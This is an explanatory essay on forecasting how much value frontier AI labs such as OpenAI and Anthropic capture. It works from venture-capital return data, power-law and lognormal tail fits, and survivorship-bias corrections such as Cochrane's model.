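# Forecasting how much value AI developers capture from venture return base rates

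## What is being forecast, and what a base rate is

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. Most of these companies fail or stay small, and a few grow so large that they supply most of the gains. Because the record covers thousands of companies over several decades, forecasters have used it to try to predict how much AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will be worth, and how much of the value from their products they will keep.

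The forecast concerns frontier labs, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. It also matters to people outside finance. If one lab is likely to capture most of the profit, it matters a great deal who owns and governs that lab. A lab's promise to give away exceptional profits may never pay out if customers are likely to get the gains through competition instead.

### Five quantities that "worth" can mean

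Much confusion in this area comes from mistaking a forecast of one quantity for a forecast of another. Suppose a company called Harrow sells appointment software to dental clinics. A thousand clinics use it, and each saves $10,000 a year in staff time, so the software creates $10 million a year in value for its users. Each clinic pays $3,000 a year, so Harrow's revenue is $3 million and the clinics are $7 million better off. Harrow spends $2.4 million on salaries and servers, leaving $600,000 in profit. Value capture is the share of the economic value created by a product that its maker keeps as profit, which in this case is 6%.

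Suppose a rival forces Harrow to cut its price to $2,500. The clinics save as much staff time as before, so the value created does not change. Revenue falls by a sixth, to $2.5 million. Profit falls by five sixths, to $100,000, and value capture drops to 1%. Someone could correctly forecast how useful the software would be and still be badly wrong about Harrow's profit.

The company's valuation depended mostly on the profits investors expected in the future. Before the rival appeared, they bought shares at a price that valued Harrow at $30 million, or 50 times its annual profit, which hardly anyone would pay for a company they expected to stay the same size. A valuation can double because investors have become more hopeful, even if the clinics save and pay the same amounts as before. Fast growth alone doesn't justify that hope. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, a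 Morgan Stanley research note, point out that a company creates value for its shareholders only when the return on its investment exceeds the cost of capital, which is roughly what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. A lab could double its revenue every year and still fail that test if each new dollar of sales required too much spending on chips.

Finally, the return multiple is the money returned to an investor divided by the money invested, so 10x means ten times the stake. Investors in the same company can have different multiples. Someone who bought into Harrow when it was worth $5 million has a very different multiple from someone who bought at $30 million. The multiple also leaves out time. A 10x multiple is a return of about 115% a year if it takes three years and about 21% a year if it takes twelve.

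### How venture funding works

Harrow's founders begin with 8 million shares. In the first funding round, which is a sale of new shares at an agreed price, an investor pays $1 million for 2 million new shares, or 50 cents each. The company now has 10 million shares, worth $5 million at that price. This is the post-money valuation, the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares after the round. Subtracting the new cash gives the pre-money valuation, $4 million. Press reports use both, so it matters which one a figure is. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, reports that the $1.4 trillion OpenAI was seeking in September 2026 excluded the money to be raised, which makes it a pre-money figure.

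One investor paid $1 million for a fifth of Harrow. The $5 million post-money valuation applies that investor's price per share to every share, though nobody has offered $5 million for the whole company. The investor's shares quite possibly carry a right to be paid first in any sale, which the founders' shares lack.

A year later Harrow issues 2.5 million more shares at $2.40 and raises $6 million. There are now 12.5 million shares, so the post-money valuation is $30 million. The first investor still has 2 million shares, but their stake has fallen from 20% of the company to 16%. This is dilution, the fall in an existing holder's percentage of a company when the company issues new shares. Harrow's valuation has risen sixfold, while the first investor's stake has gone from $1 million to $4.8 million, a multiple of 4.8x. This gap widens over many rounds. Shares that a company gives its staff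 also dilute investors, and frontier labs give a lot. Mauboussin and Callahan cite estimates that OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 exceeded 45% of its sales.

All of this is on paper until an exit, which is either the sale of the company or its listing on a stock exchange. If a larger software firm buys Harrow for $100 million, each share fetches $8 and the first investor collects $16 million, a return multiple of 16x. A listing may not settle an investor's return, because investors can hold their shares long afterwards. In Anthropic's initial public offering, the company sold about 1.10 billion new shares at $83, while existing holders sold only 23.6 million, about 2% of the offering (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also sold 313 million new shares privately, at the same price, to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Together, the new shares made up roughly 8%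 of the enlarged company. An investor who held 1% beforehand and neither bought nor sold would have ended up with about 0.92%, and their return multiple would still depend on the price when they sell.

A forecast of who gets the money from a lab doesn't necessarily predict who will run it. Shares normally carry both a vote and a claim on profits, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of its prospectus, describes a single share that has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no economic rights. A company owned by the co-founders holds that share. A separate trust, whose shares also carry no economic rights, can generally choose a majority of the board.

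Most venture investors work through funds. A fund's managers collect money from pension schemes, university endowments and rich families, invest it in a few dozen companies, and aim to return it within about ten years. They keep an annual fee, commonly around 2%, and a share of the profit, commonly around 20%. These charges make returns to the fund's backers lower than returns on the companies it invested in, so data on one cannot be substituted directly for data on the other.

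Venture fund managers expect most of their bets to fail. For example, a fund might put $1 million into each of 20 companies. Eleven return nothing, five return the stake, three return 3x and one returns 40x. The fund gets back $54 million on $20 million, or 2.7x before fees. Without the 40x winner, it would have got back $14 million on $19 million and lost money. The strategy makes sense because an investor can lose no more than the stake, but the possible gain has no fixed limit. A venture investor can therefore buy shares in a lab without thinking it will probably succeed, because a one-in-ten chance of 40x is an excellent bet even though it usually loses.

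### Base rates, and two ways to start a forecast

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a defined group of past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. Mauboussin and Callahan give the example of a company with $5 billion in sales that forecasts growth of 10% a year for five years. Before studying the company's plans, an analyst can count how many companies of that size managed such growth in the past.

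Starting from similar cases is called taking the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case at hand. For OpenAI, a forecaster might start from the quality of its models, its customers and its chip contracts, and reason from these to a future profit. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to popularize both terms. Critics of the inside view usually say that it produces one plausible story and leaves out the many things that could go wrong. The record of large projects is good evidence for this. Mauboussin and Callahan report figures from the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg's database of 16,000 projects from 136 countries. Just under half finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and also delivered the promised benefits.

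Planners seldom consult such figures. Some want to go ahead and prefer not to hear the odds, and others believe their project is unique, but Mauboussin and Callahan think the most likely reason is that planners do not have the data. Data are harder to get for start-ups than for bridges and tunnels, because private companies need not publish their results and failed ones often leave few records.

A forecaster can use both views, with the base rate as a starting point and the details as evidence that moves it. Bayes' theorem gives the arithmetic:

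odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the evidence is among companies that go on to succeed than among those that don't. Suppose, for illustration, that one start-up in 100 returns more than 50x, so the starting odds are 1 to 99, and that a certain pattern of early sales is 20 times as common among these winners as among the rest. A start-up with that pattern has odds of 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%, up from 1%, but it still probably won't return more than 50x.

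The evidence has to be relevant to the quantity being forecast, though. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, much faster than earlier consumer products. Mauboussin and Callahan count this in OpenAI's favour but note that many users pay nothing. The rapid growth is strong evidence about value created for users, weaker evidence about revenue, and still weaker evidence about profit.

If no past case achieved the outcome, the base rate is zero, and multiplying it by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. One common fix, which Mauboussin and Callahan mention, is to use 1 ÷ (N + 2), where N is the number of past cases. With 1,000 cases and no success, this gives about 0.1%. The result deserves little weight because it depends entirely on how many cases somebody happened to collect and doesn't account for whether the new case resembles them.

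The outside view is most open to attack over which past cases resemble the one being forecast. OpenAI is a venture-funded start-up, a software company, a heavy spender on data centres and a business that investors value at over a trillion dollars, and each description puts it in a different reference class with a different base rate. Some people would argue that a technology able to do most human work would have no precedent, so no reference class would be useful. They may be right, but many founders have thought their company was unprecedented, and nearly all of those companies turned out to fit the reference class. Mauboussin and Callahan take the middle position that base rates can change as the world changes, and that good evidence should move a forecast away from them.

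### The labs in December 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private round in May. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). They then fell below the offer price and were still below it on 25 November, but climbed to $121.04 on 3 December. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. It reportedly raised $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and plans to list in 2027 (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Google DeepMind have no share prices of their own because they belong to larger companies. xAI is part of Elon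 Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which was worth about $1.95 trillion in mid-November, and Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet.

Even for a listed company, the total depends on which shares are counted. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) put Anthropic's value on 3 December at $1.58 trillion, less than the first-day figure, although the share price had risen by a quarter. The totals differ because MarketWatch's figure implies about 13 billion shares and the first-day figure about 18 billion, as dividing each total by its share price shows. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave a value of nearly $2.2 trillion for the same day by counting all potential shares, including those that employees and others have a right to receive but do not yet hold. Investors call this count fully diluted. The $1.5 trillion at listing was also fully diluted,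 according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so the comparable figure for 3 December is $2.2 trillion.

### From return data to value capture

At $2.2 trillion, a new investor in Anthropic would need a company worth $22 trillion to make 10x, even with no further dilution. Apple, the most valuable listed company at the time of Anthropic's debut, was worth $5.1 trillion. Early venture investors typically bought into companies worth a few million dollars, so their multiples cannot simply carry over to a lab at its present size. Getting from their record to a statement about value capture takes six steps:

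1. Measure how return multiples are distributed across past venture investments, and above all how often the very large ones occur.
2. Correct for the failures that are missing from the data.
3. Turn a return multiple into a company valuation, which requires the price at which the investor entered and the dilution that followed.
4. Decide which past companies resemble a frontier lab closely enough to supply the base rate.
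5. Update that base rate on what the labs have done so far, chiefly the growth of their revenue.
6. Estimate how much of the value created by AI its developers keep as profit, once competitors, suppliers and customers have had their part.

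## How venture returns are distributed

Most of the commonly quoted figures on venture returns come from three collections of deals, compiled by Correlation Ventures, Horsley Bridge and AngelList. All three firms make their money from venture capital, and they have released summaries rather than data on individual deals.

### The deal data

Correlation Ventures, an investment firm that uses an algorithm to help choose start-ups, has the largest collection of data on venture returns. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, by the venture investor Seth Levine (2014), reports its data on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. About 65% returned less than the money invested, 10% returned 5x or more, and 4% returned 10x or more. These results were worse than the industry's rule of thumb, in which a third of companies fail, a third return the money invested and a third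 do well. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine 2019) reports a later analysis by Correlation, which found that almost two thirds of financings in the previous decade had lost money and fewer than 4% had returned 10x or more, despite a strong market.

A financing is one funding round, so a start-up that raised four rounds can appear four times, with a different multiple each time. The 4% is therefore the share of financings, not start-ups, that made 10x. The figures also don't separate early rounds from late ones. Correlation didn't release the split within the losing 65%, so those losses could in principle be total or small. LifeSciVC's *Correlation's Fresh Look At Venture Capital Returns* (2013) partly fills this gap with a different Correlation sample, which covers 7,976 deals that ended in a sale, a listing or a closure between 2003 and 2012.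 The company went out of business in 39% of these deals, another 29% returned less than the amount invested, and 32% made money.

The lack of detail about the highest returns matters more for forecasting a trillion-dollar company. *The tail that wags the dog*, an essay on outliers, splits Correlation's winners more finely: 2.5% of financings returned 10x to 20x, 1% returned 20x to 50x, and 0.5% returned 50x or more. That last group contains about 100 financings and has no upper limit, so a 60x return and a 6,000x return would both fall in it.

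Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, shared some of its records with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, reported that about 6% of the investments, with 4.5% of the dollars, generated about 60% of total returns. If "returns" here means money received, a dollar in those deals brought back about 32 times as much as a dollar in the rest. Evans, in *In praise of failure*, gives the sample as just over 7,000 investments from 1985 to 2014, around half of which lost money. Funds that returned more than 5x overall had more losing deals than funds that returned 3x to 5x, but also much bigger winners. Their deals that made over 10x averaged 64.3x, compared with 26.7x for such deals in the 3x to 5x funds.

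These figures are aggregated and anonymous, and they don't include the largest single return, the prices the funds paid, or a breakdown by stage. Horsley Bridge presumably tried to back good funds, which may be why only half of its deals lost money. Loss rates vary a lot between kinds of fund. *Some more data on Venture outcomes* (Levine, 2014) reports that, in another data set, funds under $250 million lost money on slightly over half of their investments and funds above $500 million on almost 72%.

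AngelList runs an online platform where investors back mostly young start-ups. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, examined 1,808 investments made before Series C, usually a company's third large funding round. Each was at least a year old by June 2019 and had either ended or changed in value. Many were still running, so their multiples were paper gains based on the price of the latest round. Among the profitable investments, 1% had returned 22x or more. Othman cut the chart off at 100x to conceal the largest results and disclosed only that the best one exceeded 100x. The paper does not give the share of the 1,808 investments that had lost money.

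All three collections may also miss some failures, which would make the true record worse than it looks.

In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) found the same skew in 26,522 cases from Crunchbase, a database of funding announcements. They had no valuations, so they divided the amount each start-up raised in its next round by the amount it raised in the current one, and counted a zero if no new round came within three years. The average ratio was 1.78, with most cases near or below one and a few around ten. They also rebuilt each investor's portfolio from randomly chosen deals of the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios contained no more very high ratios than the random ones. If that also holds for actual returns, a forecaster shouldn't raise the odds of an extreme outcome much just because a famous fund has invested.

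### The power law

To say anything about returns above 50x, forecasters need a curve that continues where the published figures stop. The usual choice is a power law. Its density, which gives the relative frequency of each return multiple x, is

f(x) = ((α − 1) / m) × (x / m)^(−α), for x of at least m

Here m is the smallest return that the curve allows, and α (alpha) sets how quickly large returns become rare. Adding up the density from x upwards gives the survival function, the share of deals that return x or more:

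S(x) = (m / x)^(α − 1)

Returns at least ten times as large are ten times as rare if α is 2 and a hundred times as rare if α is 3. A lower α therefore means a heavier tail.

Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023) use α = 2.05 and m = 0.35 in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction*, a study from the venture firm Moonfire. They chose these values to fit the Correlation, AngelList and Horsley Bridge figures and their own private data. On this curve, the share of deals that make 10x is (0.35/10)^1.05 = 0.0296, or about 3%. The table compares this and other values from the curve with Correlation's figures. The last entry comes from LifeSciVC's *New Data on Venture Capital Returns* (2012), which inferred from Correlation's database that 100x deals were in the top 0.25% or less.

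| Return | Power law (α = 2.05, m = 0.35) | Correlation's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1x or more | 33% | 35% |
| 5x or more | 6.1% | 10% |
| 10x or more | 3.0% | 4% |
| 20x or more | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 50x or more | 0.55% | 0.5% |
| 100x or more | 0.26% | 0.25% or less |

This is a good fit for a curve with two parameters, although the curve gives far too few deals at 5x. The curve fits Horsley Bridge's data much less well, since about half of those deals at least returned the stake and 6% made 10x, against 33% and 3% on the curve. Correlation's own numbers also vary. LifeSciVC put the top 1% of financings at around 15x in the five years to 2012, while the curve's top 1% starts at 28x.

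The curve is plainly wrong below 1x. Its lowest return is 0.35x, but more than a third of Correlation's completed deals ended with the company out of business. Farina and colleagues acknowledge this and, in their simulations, stretch the part of the curve below 1x down to zero. This lowers the average return by less than 0.2x, so it makes little difference to what follows.

### Why the average is so unstable

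The mean of a distribution is each possible return multiplied by its density, added up over all returns. For a power law this means adding up x × x^(−α), or x^(1−α), and the running total contains the term x^(2−α). When α is above 2, that term shrinks towards zero as x grows, and the total settles at

mean = m × (α − 1) / (α − 2)

When α is below 2, the term grows without limit, and so does the total. At exactly 2, the term becomes a logarithm, which also grows without limit. In both cases the mean is infinite.

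Dividing returns into tenfold bands (1x to 10x, 10x to 100x, 100x to 1,000x, and so on) shows how α affects the mean. With α = 2, each band has a tenth as many deals as the one before, but their returns are ten times as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. The bands continue without limit, so the mean is infinite. With α = 2.05, each band adds about 11% less than the previous one, so the mean is finite, but the sum converges very slowly. With α = 2.2, each band adds 37% less than the previous one.

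Even if venture returns have an infinite mean, the average of any actual set of deals is finite. It tends to rise as the set gets larger, because a larger set has more chances to include an enormous return. This makes it hard to compare averages from sets of different sizes. For this reason, Othman (2025), in *The Truth About Check Sizing*, a study of more than 15,000 seed investments (those in a start-up's first rounds), reports the 75th percentile beside the average. Othman also points out that an infinite mean, taken literally, has the strange implication that any early-stage investment would be worth making at any price.

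For the Moonfire curve, the formula gives 0.35 × 1.05 / 0.05, or 7.35x. If α is 2.2 instead, it gives 0.35 × 1.2 / 0.2, or 2.1x. The next table shows where the difference comes from.

| Return | Share of deals (α = 2.05) | Added to the mean (α = 2.05) | Added to the mean (α = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1x | 67% | 0.38x | 0.40x |
| 1x to 10x | 30% | 0.76x | 0.63x |
| 10x to 100x | 2.7% | 0.68x | 0.40x |
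| 100x to 1,000x | 0.24% | 0.60x | 0.25x |
| Above 1,000x | 0.02% | 4.94x | 0.43x |
| Total | 100% | 7.35x | 2.10x |

With α = 2.05, two thirds of the average return comes from the roughly one deal in 4,300 that returns more than 1,000x. Excluding those deals lowers the average from 7.35x to about 2.4x. It lowers the α = 2.2 average only from 2.1x to about 1.7x, so most of the difference between the two averages comes from very rare deals. Farina and colleagues mention the first outside investment in Google, at an estimated 20,000x, as one of the largest returns in recent history. Excluding only returns above 20,000x still lowers the α = 2.05 average to about 3.1x, so more than half of the 7.35x comes from returns larger than Google's.

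I would not use 7.35x as an estimate of what venture deals earn, and the curve's authors don't propose it as one.

 

Levine calculated that a fund of average Correlation deals would have turned $100 million into about $206 million before fees. The large number comes almost entirely from assuming the curve continues unchanged far beyond the data.

Small differences in α matter, and no one knows α precisely. Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture* (2015) lists sixteen estimates, from 1.68 to 2.27, based on data on venture returns, valuations and start-up growth. Fourteen are below 2, where the mean is infinite. The estimate from Correlation's data is 1.88. Many of the sixteen come from summary charts and have a likely error of 0.1 to 0.2, which is enough to move several of them across 2.

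AngelList's estimates of α fall on both sides of 2. Othman found an α of about 2.3 for the profitable deals among the 1,808. An earlier AngelList paper found an infinite mean (α below 2) for seed investments, but Othman explained in Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019) that this applied only to profitable deals, and only after the start-ups had been growing for a little over five years. *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025) adds that the result holds only for "credible" start-ups, because below some level of quality even the profitable deals don't come from a distribution with α under 2. Nobody can reliably identify the credible start-ups in advance, so the infinite mean is not much use to a forecaster.

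### How statisticians fit a tail

The survival function of a power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. For a long time, people estimated α by drawing a line through the points and measuring its slope. But many other distributions also look roughly straight over a limited range, so people using this method were too quick to conclude that their data followed a power law. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published a stricter procedure in 2009 that is now the standard.

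It begins by choosing a threshold, since a power law usually describes only the larger values. For each possible threshold m, the analyst takes the n values above it and calculates

α = 1 + n / (sum of ln(x / m) over those values)

The maximum-likelihood estimate of α is the value that makes the observed returns most probable. With a threshold of 1x and three deals at 2x, 4x and 8x, the natural logarithms add up to 4.16, so α is 1 + 3/4.16, or 1.72. The analyst chooses the threshold at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, so a hundred deals in the tail give a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish 2.05 from 2.2 with confidence.

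The next step tests whether a power law is plausible. The analyst generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and counts how many fit worse than the real data. If very few do, the analyst rejects the power law. Even if the power law passes, another distribution might fit just as well. The last step therefore compares the likelihood of the data under the power law with their likelihood under alternatives such as the lognormal, and checks whether the difference could be due to chance.

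The lognormal is the most important alternative to the power law. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. On the logarithmic chart its tail bends downwards, but if the bell curve is wide enough, a long stretch looks straight. This resemblance easily causes mistakes. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) applies the procedure to amounts of unspent bitcoin. In ten of sixteen fits, the first version of its software gave the lognormal a lower likelihood than the power law. A correct fit cannot do this, because the tail of a lognormal can come as close to a power law as one likes.

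With enough data, the comparison between a power law and a lognormal can be decisive. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) ran eleven such tests on Bitcoin data, and the lognormal fit much better in all of them. In small samples, the two tend to fit about equally well. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) tested losses from cyber attacks on 10,000 resampled data sets and found that the power law was plausible and the lognormal fit very slightly better, but not significantly. The study kept the power law because its purpose was to estimate the worst case. That choice is reasonable for an insurer, but it would build optimism into an estimate of the chance of a huge success.

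Nobody outside Correlation can run the full procedure on its financings, but the published shares allow a rough check. The share of deals returning at least a given multiple falls from 35% at 1x to 10% at 5x, which gives an α of about 1.8. It then falls to 4% at 10x and 0.5% at 50x, and both of these drops give an α of about 2.3. A true power law would have the same α throughout. Because α differs between these ranges, the choice of threshold may explain part of the gap between the 1.88 that Reaction Wheel derived from Correlation's data and the 2.3 that Othman found at AngelList. A lognormal would keep getting steeper. The shares show no sign of this between 10x and 50x, but they are rounded, and none are published beyond 50x.

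### Lognormal or power law

Both curves have plausible explanations. If every start-up goes through a long series of random percentage gains and losses over the same length of time, their values end up lognormal. A power law can arise when start-ups grow for different lengths of time. Suppose half of them drop out at each funding round and the survivors double in value. Out of 1,024 start-ups, 512 reach 2x, 256 reach 4x, and one reaches 1,024x. Doubling the return halves the number of companies that reach it, which is a power law with α = 2. *Critical volatility threshold for log-normal to power-law transition* (2026) derives the general rule, under which the tail is heavier when survivors grow faster or fewer start-ups drop out.

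Reaction Wheel uses a continuous version of this explanation. Companies grow at a constant rate g and exit at random after an average of i years, which gives α = 1 + 1/(g × i). With growth of 26% a year, compounded continuously, and an average of four years to exit, α is 1.96, close to many of the estimates. The weak point is the assumption of constant growth. Othman (2019), in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, found that the growth of startups on AngelList dropped in the second year after the seed round and kept falling. When growth slows as companies age, fewer of them become very large than the formula implies.

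Studies of returns also disagree about whether a lognormal fits. The economist John Cochrane found that it described the skewed returns of venture investments well, but Othman rejected it for AngelList. There it matched the data up to about 10x but predicted too few returns above that, which would make the platform's best return, at over 100x, "virtually impossible". This argument is weaker than it sounds because it depends on which lognormal one uses. The lognormal that matches Correlation's data at two points, with 35% of deals at 1x or more and 4% at 10x or more, puts about 0.09% of deals at 100x or more. At that rate, a sample of 1,808 would be expected to contain one or two.

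That lognormal fits the other figures fairly well. It puts 9% of deals at 5x or more, compared with 10% for Correlation and 6.1% for the Moonfire power law. Its mean is about 2.2x, close to the 2.06x that Levine calculated. It is somewhat low at 50x. The published figures give little basis for choosing between the two curves, which differ greatly outside the range those figures cover.

| Return | Power law (α = 2.05) | Lognormal |
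|---|---|---|
| 10x or more | 1 in 34 | 1 in 25 |
| 50x or more | 1 in 183 | 1 in 293 |
| 100x or more | 1 in 380 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1,000x or more | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 10,000x or more | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 400 million |

A trillion-dollar lab belongs near the bottom of this table. Someone who buys into a start-up worth $10 million that grows to $1 trillion makes 100,000x before dilution, or 10,000x if later share issues shrink their stake by 90%. Under either curve, a record of 21,000 financings would most likely contain no return that large, so finding none would be little evidence for one curve over the other. The number of returns above 1,000x would be better evidence, because the power law implies about five in Correlation's data and the lognormal probably none. Correlation could do much to settle which curve fits better by publishing that number.

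Famous cases favour the heavier tail. Othman puts Peter Thiel's early investment in Facebook at 2,200x, and under this lognormal a return like Google's 20,000x would occur about once in five billion deals, far more than have ever been made. The comparison is a little unfair, because those investors bought very early, while Correlation's figures mix early and late rounds, and a mixture of lognormals can have a heavier tail than any one of them. Still, a single lognormal almost certainly underestimates how often giant returns occur. The power law may not be accurate for them either, because it also has no upper limit, and the size of the world economy must impose one.

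### Which conclusions depend on the curve

The share of deals that lose money hardly depends on this mathematics. It is about half at Horsley Bridge and 65% to 68% in Correlation's samples because the two firms counted different deals.

A few deals also produce a large share of returns, both in the Horsley Bridge data and under the models. Deals that made 10x or more produced about 60% of returns at Horsley Bridge, compared with 47% under the lognormal, 51% under a power law with α = 2.2, and 85% with α = 2.05. Even under the lognormal, one deal in 25 produces nearly half the returns. Fund returns, which average over dozens of deals, are much less skewed but still uneven. In Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, the median fund started in 2017 stood at 1.89x, and a fund needed 4.08x to be in the top tenth.

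The mean return can be 2.1x, 7.35x or infinite, depending on changes in α that are within the margin of error. Forecasters who want an average are better off using the returns investors actually received, although these leave out huge successes that have not happened yet.

The chance of a record outcome is less certain still. At 10,000x, the probabilities from the two curves differ by a factor of more than 8,000. If two forecasters started from different curves and made the same Bayesian update on a lab's early sales, their odds would still differ by a factor of thousands. The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic past a trillion dollars is some evidence for the heavier tail, but less than it appears, since people are looking at these two companies because they grew so large.

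## How missing failures distort the data

A listed company has a new price every trading day, but a private company gets one only when it sells new shares, is acquired or goes public, and all three are more likely after it has done well. A start-up that is losing customers seldom raises money, so its last recorded price usually dates from before the trouble began. It may then close without anyone recording the closure in the databases. An average of the recorded returns therefore leaves out many of the bad ones.

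This is selection bias, which arises whenever the chance of observing a case depends on its outcome. Survivorship bias is the kind in which failures are missing. The gaps in venture data are big enough for both to matter a lot. Korteweg's research survey, *Risk and Return in Private Equity*, describes 18,237 start-ups that first raised money between 1987 and 2005. By the end of that period, 10.4% had listed, 23.4% had found a buyer and 15.9% had failed. The outcomes of the other 50.4% were unknown. Some of these start-ups were young, but many had not raised money for years. The failure rate for the whole sample could be anything from 16% to 66%, depending on how many of the unknown half failed.

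### Cochrane's correction

Correcting the data by adding the missing failures back in as zeros requires knowing how many there were. Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, estimated the whole distribution of returns from the part investors could see. The data covered 7,765 companies and about 16,600 funding rounds from 1987 to June 2000, but Cochrane could calculate a return from funding to listing or acquisition for only 3,595 of the rounds. Those returns averaged 698%, or a multiple of about 8x.

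To see how the method works in a simplified case, suppose every start-up goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold, and nobody sees its value before then. Every recorded return will be 10x, whether start-ups are good or bad investments. The returns therefore can't show how well start-ups perform, but the share that go public can. If 10% go public within a year, then 10% grew at least tenfold in a year.

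The full model is a more realistic version of this. It follows each investment in steps of three months:

1. The investment starts at a value V of $1. Over the next quarter its value changes according to

   ln(new V / old V) = γ + ln Rf + δ × (ln Rm − ln Rf) + ε

Rf is the return on Treasury bills, Rm is the return on the stock market, δ measures how strongly the company follows the market, and γ is a constant. The last term, ε, is a random draw from a bell curve and accounts for most of the variation in the company's returns.

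2. The company may then list or find a buyer, which reveals its value. The chance of this rises with value:

   chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ln V − b)))

Cochrane's estimates are a = 1.0 and b = 3.8. An investment still worth $1 therefore has about a 2% chance of an exit in any quarter. At $10 the chance is about 18%, and at $45 it is 50%.

3. A company that has not exited may fail. The chance is zero if the investment is worth more than 25 cents. Below that it rises in a straight line as the value falls, and reaches one half at 12.5 cents.

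4. Companies that neither exit nor fail stay private, and go through the same steps in the next quarter.

For any choice of γ, δ, a, b and the other parameters, this procedure gives a probability for every kind of record in the database, such as an exit at 6x after two years, a closure, or a company still private in June 2000. Cochrane then uses maximum likelihood, as in fitting a power law, to find the parameters that best fit the actual records. Companies without a return still affect the estimates, because a company that stays private for eight years has probably not grown much. The model also allows for wrong entries in the database, and Cochrane estimates that about 10% of the recorded values were errors.

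Evidence about returns that nobody recorded comes mainly from the timing of exits. Cochrane gives a rough calculation in which a company exits once its log return reaches 100%, and 10% of companies do so in the first year. This could happen if average growth is zero with a standard deviation of 78%, or if nearly all companies grow by about 87% a year. By the end of the second year, about 18% of companies would have exited in the first case and almost all in the second. In the data, more than 80% were still private at that point, so average growth must be low and the variation large.

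A strongly negative average would not fit the data either. Exits would almost stop after the first year and about a third of companies would fail within two years, whereas actual exits and failures both continued at a fairly steady pace.

### What the correction does to the average

The mean log return (the natural logarithm of the return multiple) falls from 108% to 15%, and the mean arithmetic return (the ordinary percentage gain) falls from 698% to 59%. A log return of 108% corresponds to a multiple of e^1.08, or 2.9x.

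These famous figures make the correction look larger than it is, because the uncorrected ones are total returns up to the exit and the corrected ones are returns per year. The uncorrected log return in the same data averaged 72% a year, so the correction lowers the annual log return from 72% to 15%. The arithmetic return can't be sensibly compared this way, because a few companies gained a lot within weeks, and annualizing those gains produces an average of 3.7 billion percent.

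The corrected arithmetic mean of 59% is still far above the log mean of 15%, and the reason is volatility. The standard deviation of the log return is 89% a year. A company one standard deviation above the middle multiplies its value by e^(0.15 + 0.89), or 2.8, in a year. A company equally far below the middle multiplies it by e^(0.15 − 0.89), or 0.48. The average of those two is 1.65, although the company in the middle grows by only 16%. Losses cannot exceed the stake, so the large gains pull the average up. For a lognormal distribution with log mean μ and standard deviation σ, the general rule is

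mean multiple = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Cochrane applies the rule to each quarter, where μ is 3.75% and σ is 44.5%. This gives a mean quarterly gain of 14.6%, which is roughly the 59% a year when multiplied by four, or about 73% when compounded. Either way, most of the average return comes from volatility, and under the same estimates about 43% of companies lose value in any given year.

The reliability of the 59% mean arithmetic return depends partly on whether the database recorded enough failures. Only 9% of the funding rounds ended with the company out of business, which is 18% of those with a known ending. In the Correlation Ventures sample of completed deals from 2003 to 2012, the figure was 39%. The late 1990s were unusually good for start-ups, but that may not explain such a large gap. Cochrane tested the worst case by treating every company still private in June 2000 as out of business and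 worthless, and the mean return fell only to 58%. This result is less reassuring than it seems because, to fit so many failures, the model had to let companies start failing when they were worth 150% of what the investors had paid, which is implausibly high for a failing start-up.

### Why corrected estimates still differ

Cochrane assumed that a company's chance of an exit depends on its value, not on how long it took to reach that value. Under this assumption, a start-up that doubles in a month is as likely to exit as one that takes ten years to double. Korteweg and Sorensen (2011) relaxed this in *Risk and Return Characteristics of Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurial Companies* by letting the time since the last funding round affect the chance of seeing a new price. A company that has just raised money rarely needs more right away, and one that has gone many years without raising any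 is probably in trouble. In their estimates, for a company of unchanged value, the chance peaks about five years after the last round and then declines.

They call their method a dynamic selection model because it reconstructs monthly values between the recorded prices. A month with no price counts as weak evidence that the company was doing badly, so it lowers the estimated values. The final sample had 1,934 companies, chosen so that listings and acquisitions were as common as in the full database. The fate of 43.4% was unknown, and the authors thought most of these had probably closed.

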